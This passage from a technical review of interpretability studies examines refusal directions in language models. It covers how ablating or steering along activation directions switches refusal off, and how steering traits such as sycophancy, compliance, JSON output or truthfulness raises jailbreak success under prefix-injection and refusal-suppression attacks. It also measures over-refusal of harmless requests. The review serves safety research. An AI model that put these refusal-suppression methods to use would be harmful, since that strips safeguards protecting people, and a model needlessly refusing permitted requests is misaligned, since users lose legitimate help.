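To find independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues added a fourth part to the penalty, the squared change in both cosines averaged over the layers. They searched for a direction independent of the difference in means, then for another independent of both, and so on. Several of these directions had attack success rates well above those of random vectors, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose step by step as more of them were ablated together, and with four or more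 it was higher than for the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar gain. These results are better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones.

Caution is still warranted because the penalty makes the two sides of each equation only approximately equal, and it is computed only at the last token of harmful instructions. The researchers also optimised all the directions towards the same example answers, which they had generated by steering with the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

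It is also unclear what an independent direction represents. If r is at right angles to the difference in means, then

r · (average harmful h − average harmless h) = 0

so harmful and harmless requests have the same average component along r, at least at the layer and token where the researchers computed the difference. Ablating r there cannot remove the average signal that tells the two apart. It may instead remove a constant background level that refusal depends on, or r may carry the signal at other layers. Each of these would count as a second way to switch off refusal, but neither looks much like a second detector of harm.

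For modular alignment, it matters more that these refusal directions control the same behaviour even though they are independent in the activations. A refusal direction and a sycophancy direction might likewise be independent in the activations and still both change how often the model refuses.

### The smallest number of directions that works

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how few directions are enough to control refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions, t, that can reliably both induce the behaviour by addition and suppress it by ablation. Control should improve as the number of directions rises to t and then level off. An output counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

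In tests on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and using two, three or five directions added little. The directions came from applying three standard summary methods to the activation differences for 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

This is consistent with the five-dimensional cones. The steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions that is enough for steering, while the dimension of a cone describes how large a region of working directions a search can find. In the invented model above, the steering dimensionality is one and the cone's dimension is three. Wang and colleagues also found that different methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, as expected if there is a cone.

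Different vectors can have the same effect on refusal partly because they act through the same parts of the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three refusal vectors at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. One was a difference in means, and the other two were trained on example answers in different ways. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers looked for each vector's circuit, the set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that carries the effect of steering to the output. About 10% of the connections were enough to carry 85% of the effect.

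The circuits of the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more. As a stricter check, Cheng and colleagues steered with one vector but let only the circuit they had found for another vector respond, holding all other connections at their unsteered values. Most of the steering effect remained, compared with less than 10% when they used a random circuit twice as large.

Here, two vectors with a cosine of 0.10 did not have largely separate effects, though a developer might expect them to. Some of the similarity is unsurprising because all three vectors had the same purpose and were applied at the same layer. Cheng and colleagues did not trace the circuits of representationally independent directions, which would be a more demanding test.

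The refusal direction also has many sources. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) removed the direction from the output of 28% to 48% of the attention and MLP blocks before the layer where they steer. This had 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. The paper describes this as sparse, but the signal still comes from too many blocks to be called a separate module.

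### Refusals for other reasons

These results all concern harmful requests, but Wang and colleagues also studied refusals of harmless ones, which they call refusal in general contexts. They had a model write refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless questions and took the differences between the two. Even five directions derived from these differences did not give reliable control. Ablating them hardly reduced refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it also made the text incoherent. The directions from harmful requests did little to suppress general refusals either.

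The design makes this result hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues produced general refusals in the tests by instructing the model to refuse every request. A model that refuses for this reason is following an instruction, as it would if told to answer in French, and ablation leaves that instruction in the prompt. The weak effect of ablation in Llama-2 when a system prompt was present may have a similar cause. Wang and colleagues also took the directions for harmful requests from the end of the request, but took those for general refusals from the end of a text that already contained the answer. The latter directions may track what a finished refusal looks like rather than the decision to refuse. The experiment shows that three common methods fail for this kind of refusal, but not that it needs more than five dimensions.

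In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used refusals that arise without such an instruction. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a human. The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

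Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. In Gemma-2-9B, at the strength the researchers chose, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of each kind. The researchers report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, which matters because refusal rates can hardly differ between directions when the model refuses almost everything. The wording of the refusals did vary by direction. For example, the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for human-like questions made the model stress that it is not a person.

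The directions differed more under ablation. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction from harmful requests, the models still refused 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 70% to 87% of refusals across a pooled test set. So one direction can suppress most refusals of many kinds, provided that the examples used to compute it cover those kinds. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the direction from harmful requests removed only 2% to 14% of refusals on the pooled set, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding that ablating it made refusals of harmful requests collapse.

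The measured refusal direction can also vary with language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the direction in Belarusian is close to the English one, while the direction in Bashkir has a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with English. This is partly because the Bashkir signal peaks several layers later, so a comparison at the best layer for English misses it.

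### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Developers also train models to decline when they don't know the answer, in order to reduce hallucination. If this kind of refusal shares a direction with the refusal of harmful requests, training one could change the other. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*.

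Ordinary datasets for the two kinds of refusal differ in topic and style, and a difference in means would pick that up. Son and colleagues therefore wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one set, the model cannot know the answer to the first prompt because it asks for the phone number of a fictional character. The second asks for the phone number of a resident in the user's building, which the model should withhold for privacy. Each of these has a control, a nearly identical question that the model can and should answer. The researchers kept only the sets where six models, three well-known chat models and a fine-tuned version of each, refused both prompts and answered both controls. They then computed two directions at each layer:

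d_K = average of (h for the unanswerable prompt − h for its control)

d_S = average of (h for the unsafe prompt − h for its control)

The cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, between a quarter and halfway through the network. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, gave 0.78 and 0.72. These values are far above chance.

Some of this overlap may come from the controls. The instructions for writing them favoured public institutions and official sources for both kinds of prompt. Both subtractions may therefore contain a shift from an unusual or private target to an official one, which would raise the cosine even if the shift had nothing to do with refusal. Son and colleagues checked whether shared wording explains the similarity, and found that the controls resemble each other more than the refused prompts do. We would also expect this if both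 sets of controls had the same kind of target. A second dataset of 125 matched examples gave a cosine of 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B, so the result doesn't depend on the exact prompts.

The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction, and describes the common part as dominant. This is not separate evidence. The common direction is defined as the line halfway between the two, so the projection follows from their cosine c:

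projection = √((1 + c) ÷ 2)

A cosine of c = 0.70 gives a projection of 0.92, and c = 0.79 gives 0.95. Even two directions at right angles would have a projection of 0.71. The lengths of the parts left over after projection, 0.32 to 0.39, follow from the same cosine.

A probe trained to separate unsafe prompts from their controls also separated unanswerable prompts from theirs, with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. A probe trained on the unanswerable prompts and tested on the unsafe ones reached only 0.58 to 0.63, where guessing gets 0.5. The gap appeared in all six models and in the two newer ones. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared part, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later check of whether the question is answerable.

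The probes' failure on unsafe prompts may have simpler explanations than separate refusal directions. Probes for knowledge refusals may have relied on made-up names, which the unsafe prompts don't contain. This would also explain their accuracy of about 0.95 on their own kind of prompt. The cut-off could also be at fault. If nearly all unsafe prompts and their controls fell on the same side of a cut-off chosen for unanswerable prompts, accuracy would be near 0.5 even if the probe ranked them correctly. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so reporting it would have helped distinguish a bad cut-off from a bad direction.

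The directions for the two kinds of refusal diverge towards the end of the network. Son and colleagues took d_K at the final layer, removed the part it shares with d_S, and used the remainder as a reference direction. They then projected d_K and d_S at each layer onto it. Both projections stayed near zero through most of the network, and in the last layers d_K's became positive and d_S's negative. The signs at the final layer have to be opposite, because the shared part lies along the line halfway between the two directions, so their remainders point opposite ways. The timing of the divergence is informative, although activations usually grow larger in later layers, which exaggerates a late rise. The divergence was still concentrated in the late layers when the researchers took the reference direction from other layers.

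They also looked at which words each direction makes more likely. The common direction makes words such as "sorry" more likely relative to words such as "sure", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. But d_K and d_S are already 37° to 46° apart at the layer where they are closest, so the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt well before its last layer.

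To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Son and colleagues added each one while the fine-tuned models answered control prompts. Both directions generally increased refusals of both kinds of control prompt, strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and weakly in Gemma. In one printed example, adding the part specific to knowledge led the model to cite missing information, while adding the part specific to safety led it to cite safety concerns. They do not report ablating the safety direction and counting how often the model still admits ignorance. The nearest evidence is the 30% to 50% of unrelated refusals that survived in the experiment by Joad and colleagues.

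The steering test counts stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which may overstate the effect. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B along three directions for knowledge-based refusal, which were 50° to 81° apart. Steering along each direction turned most confident wrong answers into text that began like a refusal, but only about a third of these became full refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Without steering, forcing the model to begin with the same words also produced full refusals about a third of the time.

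### Training a model to admit ignorance

The shared direction suggests that a model trained to say "I don't know" will also refuse more requests for safety reasons, including harmless ones. Son and colleagues fine-tuned their models for each kind of refusal separately, and then for one after the other in both orders. The table gives the share of safe prompts refused in XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous, and the share of questions refused in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

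| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe prompts refused** | | | |
| Before training | 26.4% | 35.3% | 82.8% |
| Knowledge training only | 59.6% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2% | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8% | 65.8% | 84.2% |
| **Trivia questions refused** | | | |
| Before training | 17.2% | 24.5% | 12.2% |
| Safety training only | 32.3% | 40.0% | 41.9% |

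Training for ignorance more than doubled refusals of safe prompts in Llama and raised them by about 20 percentage points in Qwen. Gemma's refusal rate fell, but it started at 83%, so it had little room to rise. Safety training made all three models refuse more trivia questions and answer fewer correctly. In Llama, correct answers fell from 63% to 49%.

This looks like a failure of separate training in both directions, but the shared direction may not be the cause. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on unrelated data for comparison, and some of the training harmed general abilities. For instance, knowledge training lowered Llama's score on school mathematics from 66% to 42%. Some baselines are also odd. The untrained Llama refused only 21% of one set of harmful requests, although Arditi and colleagues found that such models refuse nearly all of them.

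The order of training made a large difference. When safety training came second, all three models refused safe prompts much less often than they did originally, and they still gave fewer wrong answers to trivia questions than before any training. In Llama, wrong answers fell from 20% to 12%, while correct answers fell from 63% to 57%. Refusals of safe prompts probably fell because the safety data also included harmless requests that the model should answer, which corrected the excess refusals from the first stage. The researchers chose this order because it did best on these same tests, so the figures make it look somewhat better than it is.

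But the two directions hardly separated. Their peak cosine in Llama fell from 0.79 to 0.75 after both stages, and the changes in the other two models were about as small or smaller. The training data improved both behaviours even though most of the overlap remained. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance may therefore do better to include harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the training data, and test for excess refusals afterwards, than to try to separate the two directions.

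## How steering other traits changes refusal

Admitting ignorance and refusing a dangerous request are both ways of declining to answer, so it is not very surprising that they share a direction. Li and colleagues steered six chat models along directions for traits with no obvious link to refusal, like openness and sycophancy, and counted how many harmful requests the models then answered.

### Nine traits under three conditions

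The models were Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B, and Qwen2.5 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B. The nine traits were sycophancy, openness, hallucination, survival instinct, self-awareness, corrigibility (accepting correction), a preference for immediate rewards, willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. For each model, the researchers added the vectors at a single layer, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, both as written and with each of two simple, published attacks applied.

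Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Both extremes occurred under attack, and without an attack the change was usually below 15 points. In one much larger case without an attack, Li and colleagues raised the rate from 4% to 42% by steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness. That figure may not be typical even of this vector. A follow-up paper, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), used a different judge and found a rise of only 8 points when steering the same model towards the same trait at the same layer and strength.

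Attacks may amplify the effect because they lower a request's refusal component before steering lowers it further. In the worked example, steering alone did not make the invented model answer the blatant request. But if an attack had already lowered the request's refusal component from 12 to 7, losing another 3 would have been enough. A developer who tests a steered model only on plainly worded requests will therefore miss most of the lost safety margin. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found a similar gap when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests or to hallucinate less. The steered models largely passed standard checks for side effects, but they were consistently less safe when the test inputs differed from the usual ones.

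Steering towards sycophancy, openness or self-awareness generally made the models easier to attack, while steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. So a developer who steers against sycophancy would tend to strengthen refusal, but one who steers against opposition to LGBTQ rights would tend to weaken it. Both changes look like improvements, and the developer couldn't tell from the traits' names which one weakens refusal.

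Steering that lowers the attack success rate can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Li and colleagues measured these false refusals in the Qwen models for two of the vectors. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased them, while the one for self-awareness reduced them. For at least these two vectors, steering seems to have changed the model's general tendency to refuse rather than its ability to recognise harm.

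### Predicting the effect from the cosine

Li and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on geometry. For each vector, they computed the change in attack success rate per unit of steering:

slope = (rate at m = 1.5 − rate at m = −1.5) ÷ 3

They then fitted a straight line through the slopes for each model:

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ × (cosine with the refusal direction)

If overlap with refusal matters, γ₁ should be negative, because a vector that points along the refusal direction should make attacks fail. γ₁ was negative in nearly every fit. The table shows R², the share of the variation in slopes that the cosine explains.

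| Model | No attack | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The paper's main analysis uses the prefix-injection attack. Under this attack, the cosine predicts the effect of steering with an R² of 0.85 or more in five models, but has no relationship with it in the 3B model. Steering changed the 3B model's attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average, so there was hardly any variation to explain. The cosine does predict the effect in this model under the other two conditions.

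Each fit uses only nine vectors, one per trait, so an R² of 0.87 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. The cosines also fall into two groups, one clearly negative and one clearly positive, so much of the fit comes from the contrast between the groups. The pattern appears in six models, which is reassuring, but all six were tested on the same nine traits, with vectors made the same way. It may not hold for other traits, since Ong and colleagues found no such relation for refusal in their larger set of behaviours.

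The line was also steeper in larger Qwen models. Under prefix injection, γ₁ went from −125 at 7 billion parameters to −193 at 32 billion. At −193, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 raises the attack success rate by about 19 points per unit of steering, leaving aside the constant γ₀. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. However, a longer vector pushes further along the refusal direction at the same cosine, so longer vectors in larger models would also make the line steeper. This is plausible, since Li and Kasneci had to halve their training multipliers for Qwen 14B because its activations are larger at the layer they steer. Replacing the cosine with |v| × cosine would have separated the two explanations.

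### Removing the refusal component

A correlation across nine traits doesn't show that the overlap causes the damage, so Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, as in the worked example with v⊥, and steered again. If the overlap were the whole cause, the attack success rate should have stayed near its unsteered level.

Removing the refusal component from the steering vectors left most of their effect on attack success rate intact. Under prefix injection, the original vectors changed Qwen 14B's attack success rate by 20.6 points on average, ignoring the sign. Without the refusal component, they still changed it by 17.4 points. Averaged over the three conditions, removing the component reduced the effect by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the 3B model. The reduction was consistent, so the refusal component probably causes some of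 the effect.

Li and Kasneci repeated the test with three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and seven conditions, six of them attacks. Removing the refusal component eliminated only 13% of the increase in attack success in Qwen 7B and 15% in Llama-3.1 8B, but 45% in Qwen 14B.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor remedy

It may seem odd that a quantity can explain 87% of the variation while removing it eliminates only 20% of the effect. There is no contradiction, because R² measures how well the cosine predicts differences between vectors, and not how much of the effect passes through the refusal component. Suppose that a vector affects refusal through its cosine c with the refusal direction and also through some other property u:

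effect = −(a c + b u)

If u happens to rise and fall with c across the nine traits, so that u = k c, then

effect = −(a + b k) c

and the cosine predicts the effect perfectly, with an R² of 1. Removing the refusal component sets c to zero but leaves u alone, so it removes only the share a ÷ (a + b k). With a = 10 and b k = 40, that is 20%.

Part of the discrepancy may also come from how Li and colleagues scored the two experiments. The slope subtracts the result of negative steering from that of positive steering, so any damage that occurs in both directions cancels out. The test of the repair averages absolute changes, so that damage counts in full. For instance, Li and Kasneci found that under one attack on Llama-3.1 8B, the rate rose by 37 points at a multiplier of 1.5 and by 13 points at −1.5. The slope is about 8 points per unit, which reflects only the difference between the two increases,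 while averaging the absolute changes gives 25 points. The scoring can't be the main explanation in the original study if reversing the vectors roughly reversed their effects there, but recomputing the slopes after the repair would have made the comparison cleaner.

That leaves the question of what u could be. There are at least three candidates, and they make different predictions.

If refusal has several directions, as the work on refusal cones suggests, removing a vector's overlap with one of them can leave its overlap with the others. In the abstract of the published version, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap with a refusal "subspace", which favors this explanation. If it is right, removing the overlap with all the known directions should eliminate most of the damage.

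**Regeneration in later layers.** Later layers may respond to the repaired vector by lowering the refusal component, as in the worked example. If so, the component should match its unsteered value at the steered layer but fall below it in later layers. Holding it at the unsteered value in every later layer should restore refusal. Removing more directions at the steered layer may not help.

A steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction may correlate with weaker refusal without causing it. For example, vectors that point away from the refusal direction might also make the model more agreeable or more inclined to start answering immediately, and those changes might weaken refusal. If so, restoring the refusal component in later layers would not help much, and vectors that don't overlap with the refusal direction could also weaken refusal.

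Li and colleagues discuss the first two possibilities. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the third in *The Rogue Scalpel* by steering models in random directions. The unsteered models answered none of the 100 harmful requests. With a random vector, Llama-3.1 8B answered 4.6% of them on average and Qwen2.5 7B answered 3.8%. Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features and compared the 30 most harmful with the refusal direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.027, close to the chance level. The worst feature made the model answer 35 of the 100 requests, and its cosine similarity was 0.005.

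So refusal can break down without any noticeable overlap at the steered layer. Regeneration is still possible, since a later layer could turn an unrelated push into a loss of refusal. Random steering did less harm when Korznikov and colleagues applied it late in the network, as we would expect if the damage arises in the layers after the steered one. The pushes were also large, about 50% to 75% of the typical length of an activation, so they may have disturbed the model in ways that a moderate trait vector does not.

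General disturbance can't explain everything that Li and colleagues saw, because it should weaken refusal whichever way the vector points, and many of their vectors strengthened refusal in one direction. Their evidence that steering left the models' general abilities intact is thin. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, changed by as much as 12 points in Qwen 7B. Gemma's score stayed at 22%, but that is below the 25% expected from guessing. On a trivia test, each of the four Qwen models had the same score, to the decimal, with every vector and with none. Perhaps the steering was not active during that test, since Li and Kasneci found drops of up to 9.5 points on trivia questions in Qwen 14B.

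### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci used gradient descent to search for the harmful part of each vector, without assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. They looked for a single direction whose removal would make the steered model refuse as the unsteered one does, while keeping the vector's intended effect and avoiding new refusals of harmless requests. After removing this direction, they scaled the vector back to its original length. The table shows the mean attack success rate over the three traits and seven conditions, at a multiplier of 1.

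| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal component removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The learned direction worked far better. On average, the vectors kept 88% of their intended effect in Qwen 14B and slightly exceeded their original effect in the other two models. False refusals rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors. This is good evidence that a developer can steer these traits without the full loss of refusal.

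It is weaker evidence that the vectors contained a harmful component that the method removed. Removing a freely chosen direction from a vector v and then restoring its length can produce any vector w of the same length within 90° of v. This only requires removing the part of v perpendicular to w. The search could therefore have added something protective instead of removing something harmful. The Qwen results suggest that it did, because the models' attack success rates fell below the unsteered level, and undoing the damage would only have returned them to that level.

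In both Qwen models, steering with either a positive or a negative multiplier lowered the average success rate of several attacks below the unsteered level. If the protective ingredient were simply a push towards refusal, reversing its sign would have weakened refusal, so that explanation doesn't fit either. The new vectors may interfere with the attacks themselves.

Li and Kasneci also let the method remove two, four or eight directions at once, and found no better overall trade-off than with one. This test can't show that the relevant part of refusal is one-dimensional. However many refusal directions there are, the part of a single vector that lies in their span points in just one direction, so removing that direction removes all of it.

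Cosine similarities between the directions learned for different traits ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, so the directions overlap far more than chance but are not the same. When the researchers averaged the three directions for Qwen 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used in the search, the vector's increase in attack success fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. Some of the problem therefore seems to be common to different traits, while the rest has to be fixed separately for each vector. This is consistent with several refusal directions, though a common response in later layers could produce the same pattern.

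The sycophancy vector also had a larger side effect than intended effect. It raised the mean attack success rate by 10.6 points but the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so a developer who measured only sycophancy would conclude that the vector did almost nothing.

### Steering for compliance and for JSON

The traits in these studies concern character or attitudes. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) instead tested two vectors that a developer might use just to make a product more convenient. One makes the model more compliant, so that it refuses fewer harmless requests. The other makes it answer in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. They used Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B.

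Both vectors had their intended effects. Compliance steering reduced Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised Llama-2's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%. Both also weakened refusal in tests on 400 harmful requests. With no attack, compliance steering raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% (4% to 36% in another of the paper's tables), and JSON steering raised Llama-2's from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack on Llama-2 succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 95% with compliance steering and about 89% with JSON steering.

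The compliance result is the less informative of the two because the compliance vector is a reversed refusal vector. Xiong and colleagues obtained it by contrasting refusals with compliant answers and then reversing the sign. Although the instructions in the examples were harmless, the vector can still suppress refusal in general. The choice of strength may have made matters worse. According to the description of the tuning, the researchers looked for good answers to ordinary questions and a low refusal rate on a set of harmful ones. A developer who wanted only fewer false refusals would have had no reason to prefer a low refusal rate on harmful questions.

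The JSON vector's effect on refusal is harder to dismiss because its example pairs differed only in whether the prompt asked for JSON. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the vector weakens refusal in the first few words of the response. Chat models usually refuse with a stock opening such as an apology, and the rest of the response follows from it. If steering makes the model open with a bracket instead, it is more likely to go on to answer the request. This would be a form of confounding, because the vector would weaken refusal by changing how responses begin, regardless of its cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

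In support of this account, they show that steering changes the model's word probabilities most at the start of the answer. But any vector that produces JSON has to change the first token, so the finding doesn't show that this change causes the loss of refusal. Steering only after the first few tokens would be a more direct test. They also plot the activations in two dimensions and find that steering moves about 60% of the harmful prompts into the region of the harmless ones. They rightly treat the plot as only an illustration, since it compares steered harmful prompts with unsteered harmless ones. Steering would have moved the harmless prompts too, and the two groups might have stayed just as far apart.

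The geometric account doesn't fully explain the effects of another formatting vector. When Li and Kasneci steered Qwen 7B towards shorter answers, the mean attack success rate rose by 8 points, but the change under individual attacks ranged from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 26. The vector has the same cosine with the refusal direction under every attack, so the cosine alone can't explain why the success rate rose under some attacks and fell under others. The effect must also depend on how each attack works.

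A developer may be able to avoid much of the damage without knowing its exact cause. Xiong and colleagues built a second compliance vector for Llama-3 from examples that paired harmless requests with compliant answers and harmful requests with refusals. On harmful requests with no attack applied, the attack success rate was 5% with this vector, 36% with the original vector and 4% without steering. Under the automated attack, the rates were 76%, 93% and 73%. The test provides little evidence of how much usefulness the new vector preserves, because the unsteered model refused only 2 of the 100 harmless requests, and the new vector reduced that to 1.

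## When making a model more truthful weakens refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that three ways of making Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful also made it answer harmful requests more often. Son and colleagues had earlier seen roughly the opposite when training for ignorance made two of their three models refuse more.

### Two published methods

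Inference-Time Intervention, or ITI, steers attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step of each layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. In the original paper, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), the researchers trained a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, chose the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted their outputs:

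x' = x + α σ θ

Here x is the head's output, θ is a unit vector that points towards true answers, σ is the standard deviation of the outputs along θ, and α sets the strength of the intervention. On Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, ITI raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%.

*TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) trains an autoencoder that maps activations into separate spaces for meaning and truthfulness. It edits only the truthfulness part and maps the result back to activations. This improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA by an average of 20% across 13 models.

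Mahmoud and colleagues applied both methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. Both methods raised the TruthfulQA score and the attack success rate.

With ITI, Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters answered 26%, 9% and 21% of AdvBench prompts and 14%, 24% and 8% of StrongReject prompts. These models normally refuse nearly all such prompts, so the increase is probably real, but it has no clear relation to model size. The 13B model answered the smallest share of AdvBench prompts but the largest share of StrongReject prompts.

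The strength of the edit may matter a great deal. ICTNLP, which developed *TruthX*, released code that uses a strength of 4.5 for multiple-choice questions and 1.0 for written answers. Mahmoud and colleagues don't give the strength they used. If they used the multiple-choice setting for harmful requests, their edit was much stronger than the one the developers use for written answers.

### A dose curve for one direction

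To vary the strength systematically, Mahmoud and colleagues made a hallucination direction of their own with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the model's original table of weights W₀ unchanged and train a small addition to it:

output = W₀x + BAx

The table A reduces the input x to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers into a vector as long as the output. The number r is the rank of the addition. At rank 1, A is a single list of numbers a, and B is a single list b, so

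BAx = (a·x) b

The added vector then always lies along b, and the input determines only how far it goes. Mahmoud and colleagues applied a rank-1 LoRA to an MLP's output matrix, which writes to the residual stream, so b is a direction in activation space. In Llama-3-8B this matrix has about 59 million entries, while a and b together have 18,432.

They trained the addition on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers, so a positive coefficient pushes the model towards hallucination and a negative one pushes it away. The table shows the main results on harmful requests and on held-out TruthfulQA questions.

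| Coefficient | AdvBench attack success | StrongReject attack success | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 14.4% |
| −2 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| −3 | 27.9% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| −5 | 74.8% | 66.5% | 26.1% |

At a steering strength of −2, the model answered only a few more harmful requests than without steering, but its truthfulness score rose by only 1.2 points. That gain may be noise, because at −1 the score was 0.6 points lower than without steering. At −3 the gain was half of that at −5, and the model already answered more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests. So no tested strength made the model substantially more truthful without a large loss of refusal.

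We would expect the sudden rise between −2 and −3 if refusal depends on a threshold, as in the worked example. If most requests in a test set are about equally far above the threshold, they cross it at about the same strength. A developer who extrapolated linearly from the harm measured at −1 and −2 would badly underestimate the harm at −3.

Mahmoud and colleagues don't say which measure they used for the TruthfulQA scores in this experiment. Elsewhere in the paper, the unsteered model gets 34.8% on the benchmark's usual multiple-choice measure, so the 14.4% must come from a different one. The choice of measure affects what "more truthful" means here.

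### Could the model simply be breaking down?

Korznikov and colleagues showed that even steering in random directions can weaken refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues report no comparison with random directions and no measure of the steered model's coherence.

Some of their results count against a general breakdown. The TruthfulQA score kept rising up to the highest dose, and Llama Guard would be unlikely to mark gibberish as unsafe. The steered answers they print are mostly fluent. Random steering also seems too weak to explain the whole effect, since it made the closely related Llama-3.1 8B answer only 4.6% of harmful requests on average. That is enough to explain the result at −2, but it is far below the results at −3 and −5. The comparison is rough because the two studies steered in different places and by different amounts.

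But some of the printed answers are garbled. One begins "I'm't excited to talk about a virus", and another "I'm'd be happy to help you". Llama-3 often starts a refusal with "I can't", and the stray "'t" in the first answer looks like a remnant of that phrase. The vector may work partly by disrupting the first few words of a refusal, as Xiong and colleagues suggested for their JSON vector. If so, its effect on refusal might have little to do with truth.

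Larger positive coefficients would have been a useful control. If +5 had also raised the attack success rate, disturbance would be the likely cause, whereas with a shared direction, refusal should hold or get stronger. The only positive coefficient in the paper is +1, at which the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 0.8% to 0.2%, or by about three requests.

ITI can disturb a model considerably too. The researchers who developed it compared it with random directions, but for truthfulness and not for refusal. They also measured how well the steered models predict text. In Vicuna, another early chat model, the prediction loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.73 multiplies the typical probability by

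e^(−0.73) ≈ 0.48

ITI roughly halved it. A general disturbance of this size could weaken refusal even if truthfulness and refusal were unrelated.

### What counts as truthful

Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness as giving correct answers while withholding as little harmless information as possible. Under this definition, a needless refusal makes a model less truthful. An accurate answer to a sensitive question can count as both more truthful and less safe, so part of the trade-off follows from the definitions.

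Their example is a question about race and crime in the United States. The ordinary model declines to answer, while the "truthful" model gives a crime rate for each of six groups and attributes the figures to the FBI. All six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, which would be very unlikely in real statistics, so the model probably hallucinated them.

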